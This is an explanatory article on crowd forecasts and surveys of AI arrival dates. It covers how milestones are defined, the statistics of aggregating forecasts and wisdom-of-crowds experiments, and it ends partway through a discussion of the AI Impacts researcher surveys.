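# Crowd forecasts and opinion surveys on when advanced AI will arrive

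## What is being forecast, and who is asked

Crowd forecasts of advanced AI combine many people's estimates of when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human ability. Researchers have collected such estimates since the early 1970s, and forecasting websites, betting markets and polling firms now do so too. They usually publish a single aggregate forecast, most often the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

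Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, but they answer different questions and come from different groups of people. In February, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) even odds of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel survey of April and May, said 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They are a small team, not a crowd, but people quote their dates alongside the others.

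### What counts as arrival

AGI is the loosest of the terms. It means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, so whoever runs a survey has to decide how much counts as "most" and which people the AI must match. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's fairly demanding threshold, the system must be on the market and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to the same post instead sets the bar at top human performance, with no limit on cost.

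Two other terms come from the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to both questions to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording excludes deployment.

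Suppose that in 2032 a company sells a system that does all desk work, from tax law to programming, better than the best professionals and for less money, but no machine can repair a leaking pipe. AGI would exist by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. HLMI would not, because it covers all tasks, including pipe repair, and neither would FAOL, because it covers all occupations, including plumbing. The Metaculus question would also stay open, since its definition includes robotic abilities. Lifland and colleagues would count their milestone as met, because AI research is desk work. If the system instead cost three times a human wage, it would still meet the institute's definition, but it would fail the HLMI definition even for desk work, because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people.

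So a forecaster could, without contradiction, give AGI an early date and HLMI a late one. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 put the two 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Under a loose enough definition, the milestone may already have been reached. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 22.3% of them said such a system already exists.

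### What a median year means

A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. That chance starts near zero and rises over time. The median is the year when it crosses 50%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are the years when it crosses 25% and 75%.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It would be a mistake to report this as "AGI in 2034". The quarter of the probability between 2027 and 2034 comes to an average of three or four percentage points a year, so on this forecast AGI is very unlikely to arrive in 2034 itself. The next quarter is spread over eleven years, and the last covers everything after 2045, including never. Someone with the same median but quartiles of 2032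 and 2037 would be much more confident about the timing and have a different view of how urgent preparation is, but reporting only the median would hide that difference.

Some medians also assume that AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100, then the year they would expect it if it does come. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), though multiplying medians from two separate questions is only a rough guide.

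Researchers also disagree widely with one another. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers that AI Impacts collected in October 2023 and merged the HLMI and FAOL questions into one curve. On that curve, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that such AI arrives by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 60% or more. Adamczewski advises against reducing these forecasts to a single year, and it's hard to see a good argument for doing so other than brevity.

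Researchers use two question formats to estimate a respondent's probability curve. In a fixed-years question, the respondent states how likely the milestone is within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. In a fixed-probabilities question, the respondent names the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues gave each format to half of their sample. In both formats, each respondent supplies three points, and the analyst fits a smooth curve to them and then combines the curves of all respondents. The fixed-years format produces later dates, even though a person with a settled timeline would give the same curve in both formats.

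### Settling and scoring a forecast

To check a forecast, someone has to compare it with what happened, using rules written in advance. Forecasters call this resolution. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives an example of how it goes wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months and, unlike most forecasters, grades the previous year's list. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so when the year is over its supporters and critics will both be able to claim they were right.

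The Forecasting Research Institute took another approach, asking its panelists to estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will one day agree that AGI exists. Panel-judged questions like this are useful where no outside fact can settle the matter, but the forecasters are then predicting opinion, partly their own.

Once questions resolve, the first thing to look at is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. The most common overall grade is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

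$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether any AI model will reach a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by the end of the year. Ana says 80% and Ben says 60%. If a model reaches it, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben 0.16. If none does, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36. Ana's greater confidence helps her a little when she is right and hurts her a lot when she is wrong. If the true chance was 60%, Ana would average 0.28 and Ben 0.24, so exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. The score also penalizes vagueness. On a set of questions where half the events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

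None of this works well for AGI itself, because AGI can arrive only once, and one event cannot show whether a person's 30% forecast was a good one. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Any evidence on accuracy has to come from smaller and nearer questions.

### The people in the crowds

AI researchers are the most clearly defined group. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who published in the previous year at leading venues. Since 2023 it has used six venues, of which NeurIPS and ICML are the best known. About one in ten of those invited replied in the latest round. The sample is broad and its members know the technology, but few have any practice in forecasting. It probably also underrepresents the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

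The "experts" on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are a different population. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists. A difference between "the experts" in one survey and "the researchers" in another may therefore only reflect who was invited.

Tournament organizers pick superforecasters for their measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That finding is evidence of skill only up to 300 days ahead.

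Users of forecasting platforms and traders on prediction markets choose for themselves whether to take part. Anyone can join Metaculus, which scores its users and combines their forecasts into one, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Traders on prediction markets stake money. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens sells for 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. Nobody checks whether either group resembles any larger population, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who answer Metaculus's AGI question are unusually keen on AI.

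Respondents from AI-focused communities are plainly self-selected. They read AI newsletters and forums, and they answer surveys because the subject already matters to them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one such group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Pollsters surveying the general public instead build or weight a sample to match the population by age, education and other traits. Most people in such a sample will have given AI timelines little thought before being asked.

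A comparison by 80,000 Hours comes close to testing how much the choice of crowd matters when the definition stays the same. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition of AGI gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record and a much deeper interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Wording can't explain this gap of nearly two decades. Timing explains some of it, because ChatGPT came out between the two exercises and Samotsvety's own dates had moved earlier since 2022. The rest presumably comes from the people, but the comparison doesn't show whether Samotsvety knew more about AI or had come to the subject already convinced.

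### The first polls, and two uses of an aggregate

In 1973, the AI pioneer Donald Michie published the earliest poll that later researchers cite. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach computing with "intelligence at adult human level". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the figures they read off Michie's graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They print these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they may well be head counts. Either way, the largest group chose more than fifty years, and those who chose twenty were wrong.

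Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 with a short fixed-probabilities questionnaire, and 170 of 549 people answered. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than AI Impacts later set for the same term. The median years were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
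|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The headline year of 2040 matches the median answer from attendees of the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the idea that the field should be building general AI. They made up 42% of the replies, and every other group had a median eight to ten years later. Some of those invited did not want to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, though three answers would hardly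 be enough to show it.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" and not to produce well-founded predictions. People who quote such surveys tend to drop this distinction, but what counts as a flaw depends on it. To record what a group believes, an aggregate needs a fair sample, a decent response rate and a question that everyone understood the same way. It can be an excellent record even if the whole group is mistaken. To predict, it needs informed people with some track record of being right, whether or not they represent anyone. The shortage of company researchers in the AI Impacts sample hardly matters for a record of what published AI researchers think, but it could matter a great deal for a prediction if the missing people have seen systems that the rest of the field has not.

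## When averaging many judgments improves a forecast

Averaging many people's answers partly cancels their mistakes, which is the main reason to expect a crowd to predict better than its members. The standard example is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers, and others had little to go on. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, found that the middle guess on the 787 usable cards was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds more than the actual weight of 1,198.

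In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went through Galton's papers and found errors in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, exactly the mean of the guesses. Galton had chosen the median because a majority of contestants would think any other figure too high or too low. The mean did better here, but one ox can't show which is better in general. The contestants were also good individual guessers. Half of them guessed between 45 pounds below the median and 29 pounds above it. Anyone who traded cattle had seen such guesses checked on a scale, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI.

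Averaging has also worked for predicting a date. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that in 1944 a researcher named Klugman asked soldiers when the Second World War would reach an armistice, and that the mean answer was more accurate than 85% of individual answers. By then, though, few soldiers can have doubted that the war would end within a few years.

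### Condorcet's jury and Surowiecki's conditions

For yes-or-no questions, the basic result dates back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority voting. Suppose each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If $p$ is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Adding voters makes the majority less reliable if $p$ is below one half.

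| Voters | Majority is right if $p$ = 0.6 | Majority is right if $p$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the best jury has one member. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of political arguments that rest on theorems like Condorcet's, objects that people who use these theorems tend to assume the competence on which their conclusions depend. The same objection applies to a crowd asked whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Condorcet's theorem doesn't show whether the crowd's members are more likely to be right or wrong, and they have no record on comparable questions that would settle it.

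James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) gives four conditions for a wise crowd. Its members should have varied information or ways of interpreting it, form their opinions independently, and be able to draw on local or specialized knowledge, and there must be a method for combining their answers. Combining answers is easy in surveys of AI timelines, but independence is much harder to get. Respondents' opinions can be far from independent even if no one has copied anyone else.

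### The crowd's error and the average member's error

The political scientist Scott Page gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to an identity that statisticians had long used under other names. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the guesses, $c$ their mean and $\theta$ the true value. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2 .$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. For Galton's ox, Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, gives an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a variance of 2,955.4, which leaves 0.6. A typical contestant was about 54 pounds off, and the mean missed by less than a pound. (On Wallis's corrected figures it didn't miss at all.)

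The identity holds for any set of numbers, even when the crowd's forecast is poor. Suppose four people guess when an AI milestone will arrive, and it arrives in 2026.

| Guess | Years late | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 4 | 144 |
| 2035 | 9 | 81 | 25 |
| 2042 | 16 | 256 | 4 |
| 2055 | 29 | 841 | 225 |
| **Average** | **14** | **295.5** | **99.5** |

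The crowd's squared error is 295.5 − 99.5 = 196, which corresponds to an error of 14 years. Because a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error can't exceed the members' average, and here it is a third lower. But the crowd's forecast is still 14 years late because everyone erred in the same direction, so their errors couldn't cancel out.

The crowd's win also depends on squaring the errors. Without squaring, the members were late by 14 years on average, the same as the crowd, and two of the four were closer than the crowd. Squaring favors the crowd because it heavily penalizes the 2055 guess. Averaging reduces the error in years only if some guesses are too early and others too late. If the milestone had come in 2037, the members would have missed by 8.5 years on average and the crowd by 3.

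Making a crowd more diverse can worsen its forecast. Variance enters the formula with a minus sign, but a new guess also changes the average squared error. If a fifth person says 2090, the variance rises from 99.5 to 479.6, but the average squared error rises by more, from 295.5 to 1,055.6. The mean moves to 2050, which is 24 years too late. Diversity helps only if the added guesses move the mean closer to the truth, and the theorem can't be used to predict whether they will.

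Averaging professional economic forecasts can bring only a modest benefit. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of economists' forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's regular survey. The mean beat every individual in under 2% of the sets, and it beat most individuals in under 70%. In the gross domestic product forecasts, which they studied most closely, the mean's error was larger when the economists disagreed more, probably because people disagree more on hard questions.

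A crowd outperforms more of its members over many questions than on a single one. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, asked nearly 2,000 people online 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On a single question, the crowd's answer ranked on average at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd reached about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals sometimes did poorly and the crowd seldom did. The 65th percentile is more relevant to AGI forecasts because the arrival of AGI is one question, though most of the study's questions were about facts rather than the future. Still, if nobody can tell beforehand which third or so of the people will beat the crowd, its answer is sensible to use.

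### Errors that people share

How much a larger crowd helps depends on whether its members' errors are correlated. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of $s$ years, any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of $r$, and the group has no overall tendency to guess early or late. The variance of the mean of $n$ forecasts is then

$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right].$$

One can split each person's error into a shared part, with variance $rs^2$, and a private part, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging divides the private variance by the number of people and leaves the shared variance unchanged. With $s$ = 10 years, the typical size (standard deviation) of the crowd's error is as follows.

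| Forecasters | Independent errors ($r$ = 0) | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first ten forecasts. Adding a second large crowd whose errors are unrelated to the first crowd's would help far more than enlarging the first. Averaging the two crowds' forecasts would reduce the typical error from 7.1 years to 5.

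People who forecast AI can easily err in the same direction because they read the same papers, look at the same charts of benchmark scores and hear about the same product launches. If a widely shared chart exaggerates progress because the test is easier than real work, everyone who extrapolates from it will guess too early. A secret breakthrough at one company would lead everyone outside it to guess too late. Forecasters can share these errors without copying one another, as long as they rely on the same misleading or incomplete evidence.

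The spread of the answers doesn't reveal the shared error, because an error that shifts every answer equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. In the example with 1,000 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, an analyst would see answers with a standard deviation of about 7 years and calculate a margin of error of about five months either way. That margin would correctly describe how precisely the sample measured the group's opinion, but it would be far too narrow for the forecast itself, since the crowd's typical error is 7 years.

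The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since estimating the true figure would take many resolved questions. If the group also has a systematic bias, such as underrating new technology, the square of that bias adds to the expected squared error, and adding forecasters does not reduce it. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how such biases and correlations affect a crowd's advantage over its members. They proved that some rule for combining judgments, fixed in advance, always gives the crowd an advantage, but it need not be the simple average. Finding a better rule generally requires some knowledge of the members' skill.

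### When people see one another's answers

Forecasters also influence one another directly. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. The students answered every question five times, alone in cubicles, and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth. After each round, they saw the group's mean answer for two of the questions, everybody's answers for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

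When the students could see what others had said, their answers converged, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an observer would have had to include about one more answer at each end to be sure of enclosing it. The students nevertheless became more confident.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the individuals had improved. Page's identity implies this, because if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall by as much as the variance. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this but warned that an outsider who consults the group may assume the truth lies somewhere in the middle of the experts' answers, when their exchange of views has already left it near the edge. The outsider also loses information about how uncertain the matter is. Someone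 who reads that forecasters' AGI dates have converged is in the same position, and would need to know whether the forecasters had responded to new evidence or to each other.

Later experiments found that social influence can also improve the crowd's answer. Becker and two colleagues recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people connected to them and could revise their own twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the group's mean fell by 10%, even though the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%. This is probably because people whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, so the others moved toward them. In networks built around one well-connected person, the group improved or got worse depending on whether that person's first answer pulled it toward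 the truth or away from it. The benefit may not be dependable even when everyone has the same number of connections, since a second experiment by Becker, on financial forecasts, found no appreciable gain in the group's average, though individuals again improved.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, attribute much of the conflict to how the first guesses were distributed. They reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Where a few people had guessed far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a wild guess rarely came from an influential member and so counted for less. Where the first guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also have a long tail of late dates, but taking the median limits the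 effect of wild guesses without giving anyone extra influence.

The way a website displays other people's answers also affects the crowd's accuracy. Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the three latest answers, others the three most confident ones, and others the consensus so far. Only the running consensus made the crowd clearly less accurate than a crowd whose members saw no one else's answers. A forecasting site that shows newcomers the current median before they answer creates much the same conditions.

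### Combining probabilities

Many timeline questions ask for a probability instead of a date, and the method used to combine the answers can then change the result several-fold. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 2%, 20% and 50%, the mean is 24% and the median is 20%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three forecasts have odds of 1/49, 1/4 and 1. Their product is 1/196, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.172. This converts to a probability of 14.7%.

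Extremizing goes a step further and pushes the pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{a/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is each person's probability and $P$ is the pooled probability. With $a$ = 1.5, the pooled odds in the example become 1/14, a probability of 6.7%. The same three opinions can therefore produce a headline figure of 24% or 7%.

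The rules differ most in how they treat confident forecasters. If the first forecaster said 0.1% instead of 2%, the mean would fall from 24% to 23.4% and the median would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 14.7% to 5.9%. That larger fall is reasonable if the forecaster has strong evidence for such a low number, but not if 0.1% was just a careless way of saying "very unlikely". With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% would reduce the pooled probability to zero.

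The argument for extremizing is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. For example, three people might start from even odds and each find a different, independent clue that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all three clues would multiply the odds to get 343 to 27, or about 93%, so the average forecast of 70% is too low. If all three had found the same clue, 70% would be correct, and extremizing would count that clue more than once. The right power is therefore 1 when the forecasters share all their evidence, the number of forecasters when they share none, and somewhere in between otherwise.

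Much of the evidence about AI timelines is public, which is a reason to extremize these forecasts only lightly, if at all. Extremizing also treats 50% as the neutral starting point, and hardly anyone would start there when asked whether AGI will arrive within a year. Applied to a whole timeline, it makes the crowd look more certain of the date. If the pooled forecast gives a 25% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2045, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 changes these to 16% and 84%, which puts more of the probability between the two years without any new evidence. Choosing well among the rules for combining forecasts requires resolved questions to test them on. In their review of earlier work, Simoiu and colleagues found that simple rules such as the mean or median often did as well as elaborate ones.

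### Averaging dates, and the answer "never"

The mean worked well for Galton because no contestant's guess of the ox's weight was extremely wrong. It failed badly on the Zurich students' questions, where some answers were wrong by orders of magnitude. Switzerland registered 9,272 assaults in 2006, for example, and the students' first answers had a mean of 135,051, a median of 4,000 and a geometric mean of 6,039. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than the individual first answers in only 21.3% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, which is the scale of the geometric mean, the figure was 77.1%.

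An average of AGI dates can go wrong in a similar way. If one person in a hundred changes their answer from 2045 to 3000, the mean moves by nearly ten years, while the median stays the same.

When somebody answers "never", the analyst can't calculate a mean date without making up a year for that answer. Suppose five people expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and never. Entering "never" as 2200 gives a mean of 2074, and entering it as 3000 gives 2234. Leaving that person out gives 2042.5, but that is the mean only among people who think AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel date of 2050 is likewise conditional on arrival.

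The median avoids the problem as long as fewer than half the group say "never". Here the median is 2045, because "never" counts as later than every date. If three of the five said "never", that would be the median, which fairly describes the group's view. One person's forecast can have the same problem. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of never arriving has no mean arrival date, but may well have a median.

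It is more informative to average people's probabilities that AGI will have arrived by each year. Suppose one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2070. The mean of their dates is 2050, a year both rule out. Averaging their probabilities preserves the disagreement, giving a 50% chance from 2030 and 100% from 2070. A person who says "never" contributes a probability of zero in every year. With the five people above, the average reaches 60% in 2045 and 80% in 2060, and stays at 80%. The geometric mean of odds can't be used on such a group, because the one zero would keep the pooled probability at zero as long as the other four were all below 100%.

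## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, through four rounds since 2016. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the first round and by 2042 in the latest. Both years depend on who replied and on how AI Impacts merged their answers into one curve, and critics have questioned the sample and the method.

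### How the survey works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at the six venues, and found email addresses for 92% of them. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, they first offered 5% of the list $50, or an equal gift to charity, for completing the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. They offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They then sent most of the list four reminders in nine days.

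The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Mentioning human extinction might have made people with strong opinions about it more eager to take part. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered it, because the emails named some of the team and linked to earlier rounds. The paper on the first round was also the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

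The survey software split respondents between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats and gave each person a random selection of the topics. Each person was also asked about four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The HLMI question yielded 1,714 usable answers. The question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a world war to delay AI were supposed to leave that delay out of their estimates.

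The survey has kept some oddities so that its rounds are easier to compare. For example, because of a mistake in an earlier round, the fixed-years version asks about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, but about most other milestones within 10, 20 and 50.

Before the analysis, the team removed answers that contradicted themselves. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions (7%) gave lower probabilities for longer periods, such as 30% within ten years and 20% within twenty, even though anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Some of these respondents were probably careless, but such a rate among AI researchers suggests that knowing the technology and being comfortable with probabilities are separate skills.

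### Four rounds

| Round | Answers collected | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mid-2016 | 2015 authors at two venues | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | Half of the 2021 authors at two venues | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
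| 2024 | December 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The 2016 figures come from that survey's own paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the 2022 survey, the first report, *2022 ai expert survey results*, put the 50% point 37 years ahead, in 2059, but Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060, apparently because of rounding.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round. Of the 2,052 people who replied, the team removed nearly a quarter because it had invited them by mistake. That left 1,580, the number in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace and colleagues do not list wrongly invited people among their exclusions in 2023, so the two samples may not be quite alike.

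The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered, so they don't reflect any of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is much more recent. Besides the 22.3% who said that AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median answer around 2030. But the poll was small, with a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, and its definition of AGI is far easier to meet than that of HLMI.

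The big drop between 2022 and 2023 probably wasn't caused by sampling. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four added venues had brought in people with different opinions, and found that the old and new groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months. In the fixed-probabilities format, after the most extreme answers were trimmed, the average date was 12.5 years closer in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The further five-year drop by December 2024 is harder to judge because the response rate also fell by a third.

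The combined forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Compared with the 2016 respondents, those in 2023 put the 50% date 14 years earlier but the 10% date two years later.

The forecast date can change between survey rounds because new people answer or because the same people change their minds. Baobao Zhang and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks that people can do now. This date falls between the AI Impacts results for 2016 and 2022.

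Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 survey. As a group, their 50% point moved from 2062 to 2076 over three years. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so this doesn't establish that they had become more skeptical. Still, individual researchers may have changed their forecasts even though the overall date stayed around 2060 from 2016 to 2022.

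### From three answers to a curve

The smooth curve that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution. The probability that HLMI has arrived within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^{t}u^{k-1}e^{-u/\theta}\,du .$$

$k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over more or fewer years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

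In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. For someone who gave exactly these answers, a gamma curve with $k$ = 1.5 and $\theta$ = 17 years fits well, giving probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years.

AI Impacts then averages all respondents' probability curves year by year and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. The published 2047 is that year, not a date that the typical respondent named.

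Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method can't represent the view that there is a 10% chance HLMI is impossible. When respondents wrote "never" in 2023, the team entered 100 million years, which has the same effect as "never" for any date that matters. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made no difference.

### What changes under another analysis

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve often matched two of a person's answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Fitting by squared error counts this as a small miss of about ten percentage points, even though it cuts the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with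 flexible curves that go through all three points, but the combined forecast hardly changed.

Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean matters much more. Suppose five researchers give HLMI chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90% by 2040. The median is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to about 24%. If their answers for 2100 are 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the median is 95%, but the one low answer reduces the mean to about 77%. A median curve therefore starts to rise later and approaches 100% sooner than a mean curve, so it makes the group look surer of the date.

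The merged curve that Adamczewski prefers uses the median, and it includes full automation of labor, for which researchers give much later dates.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
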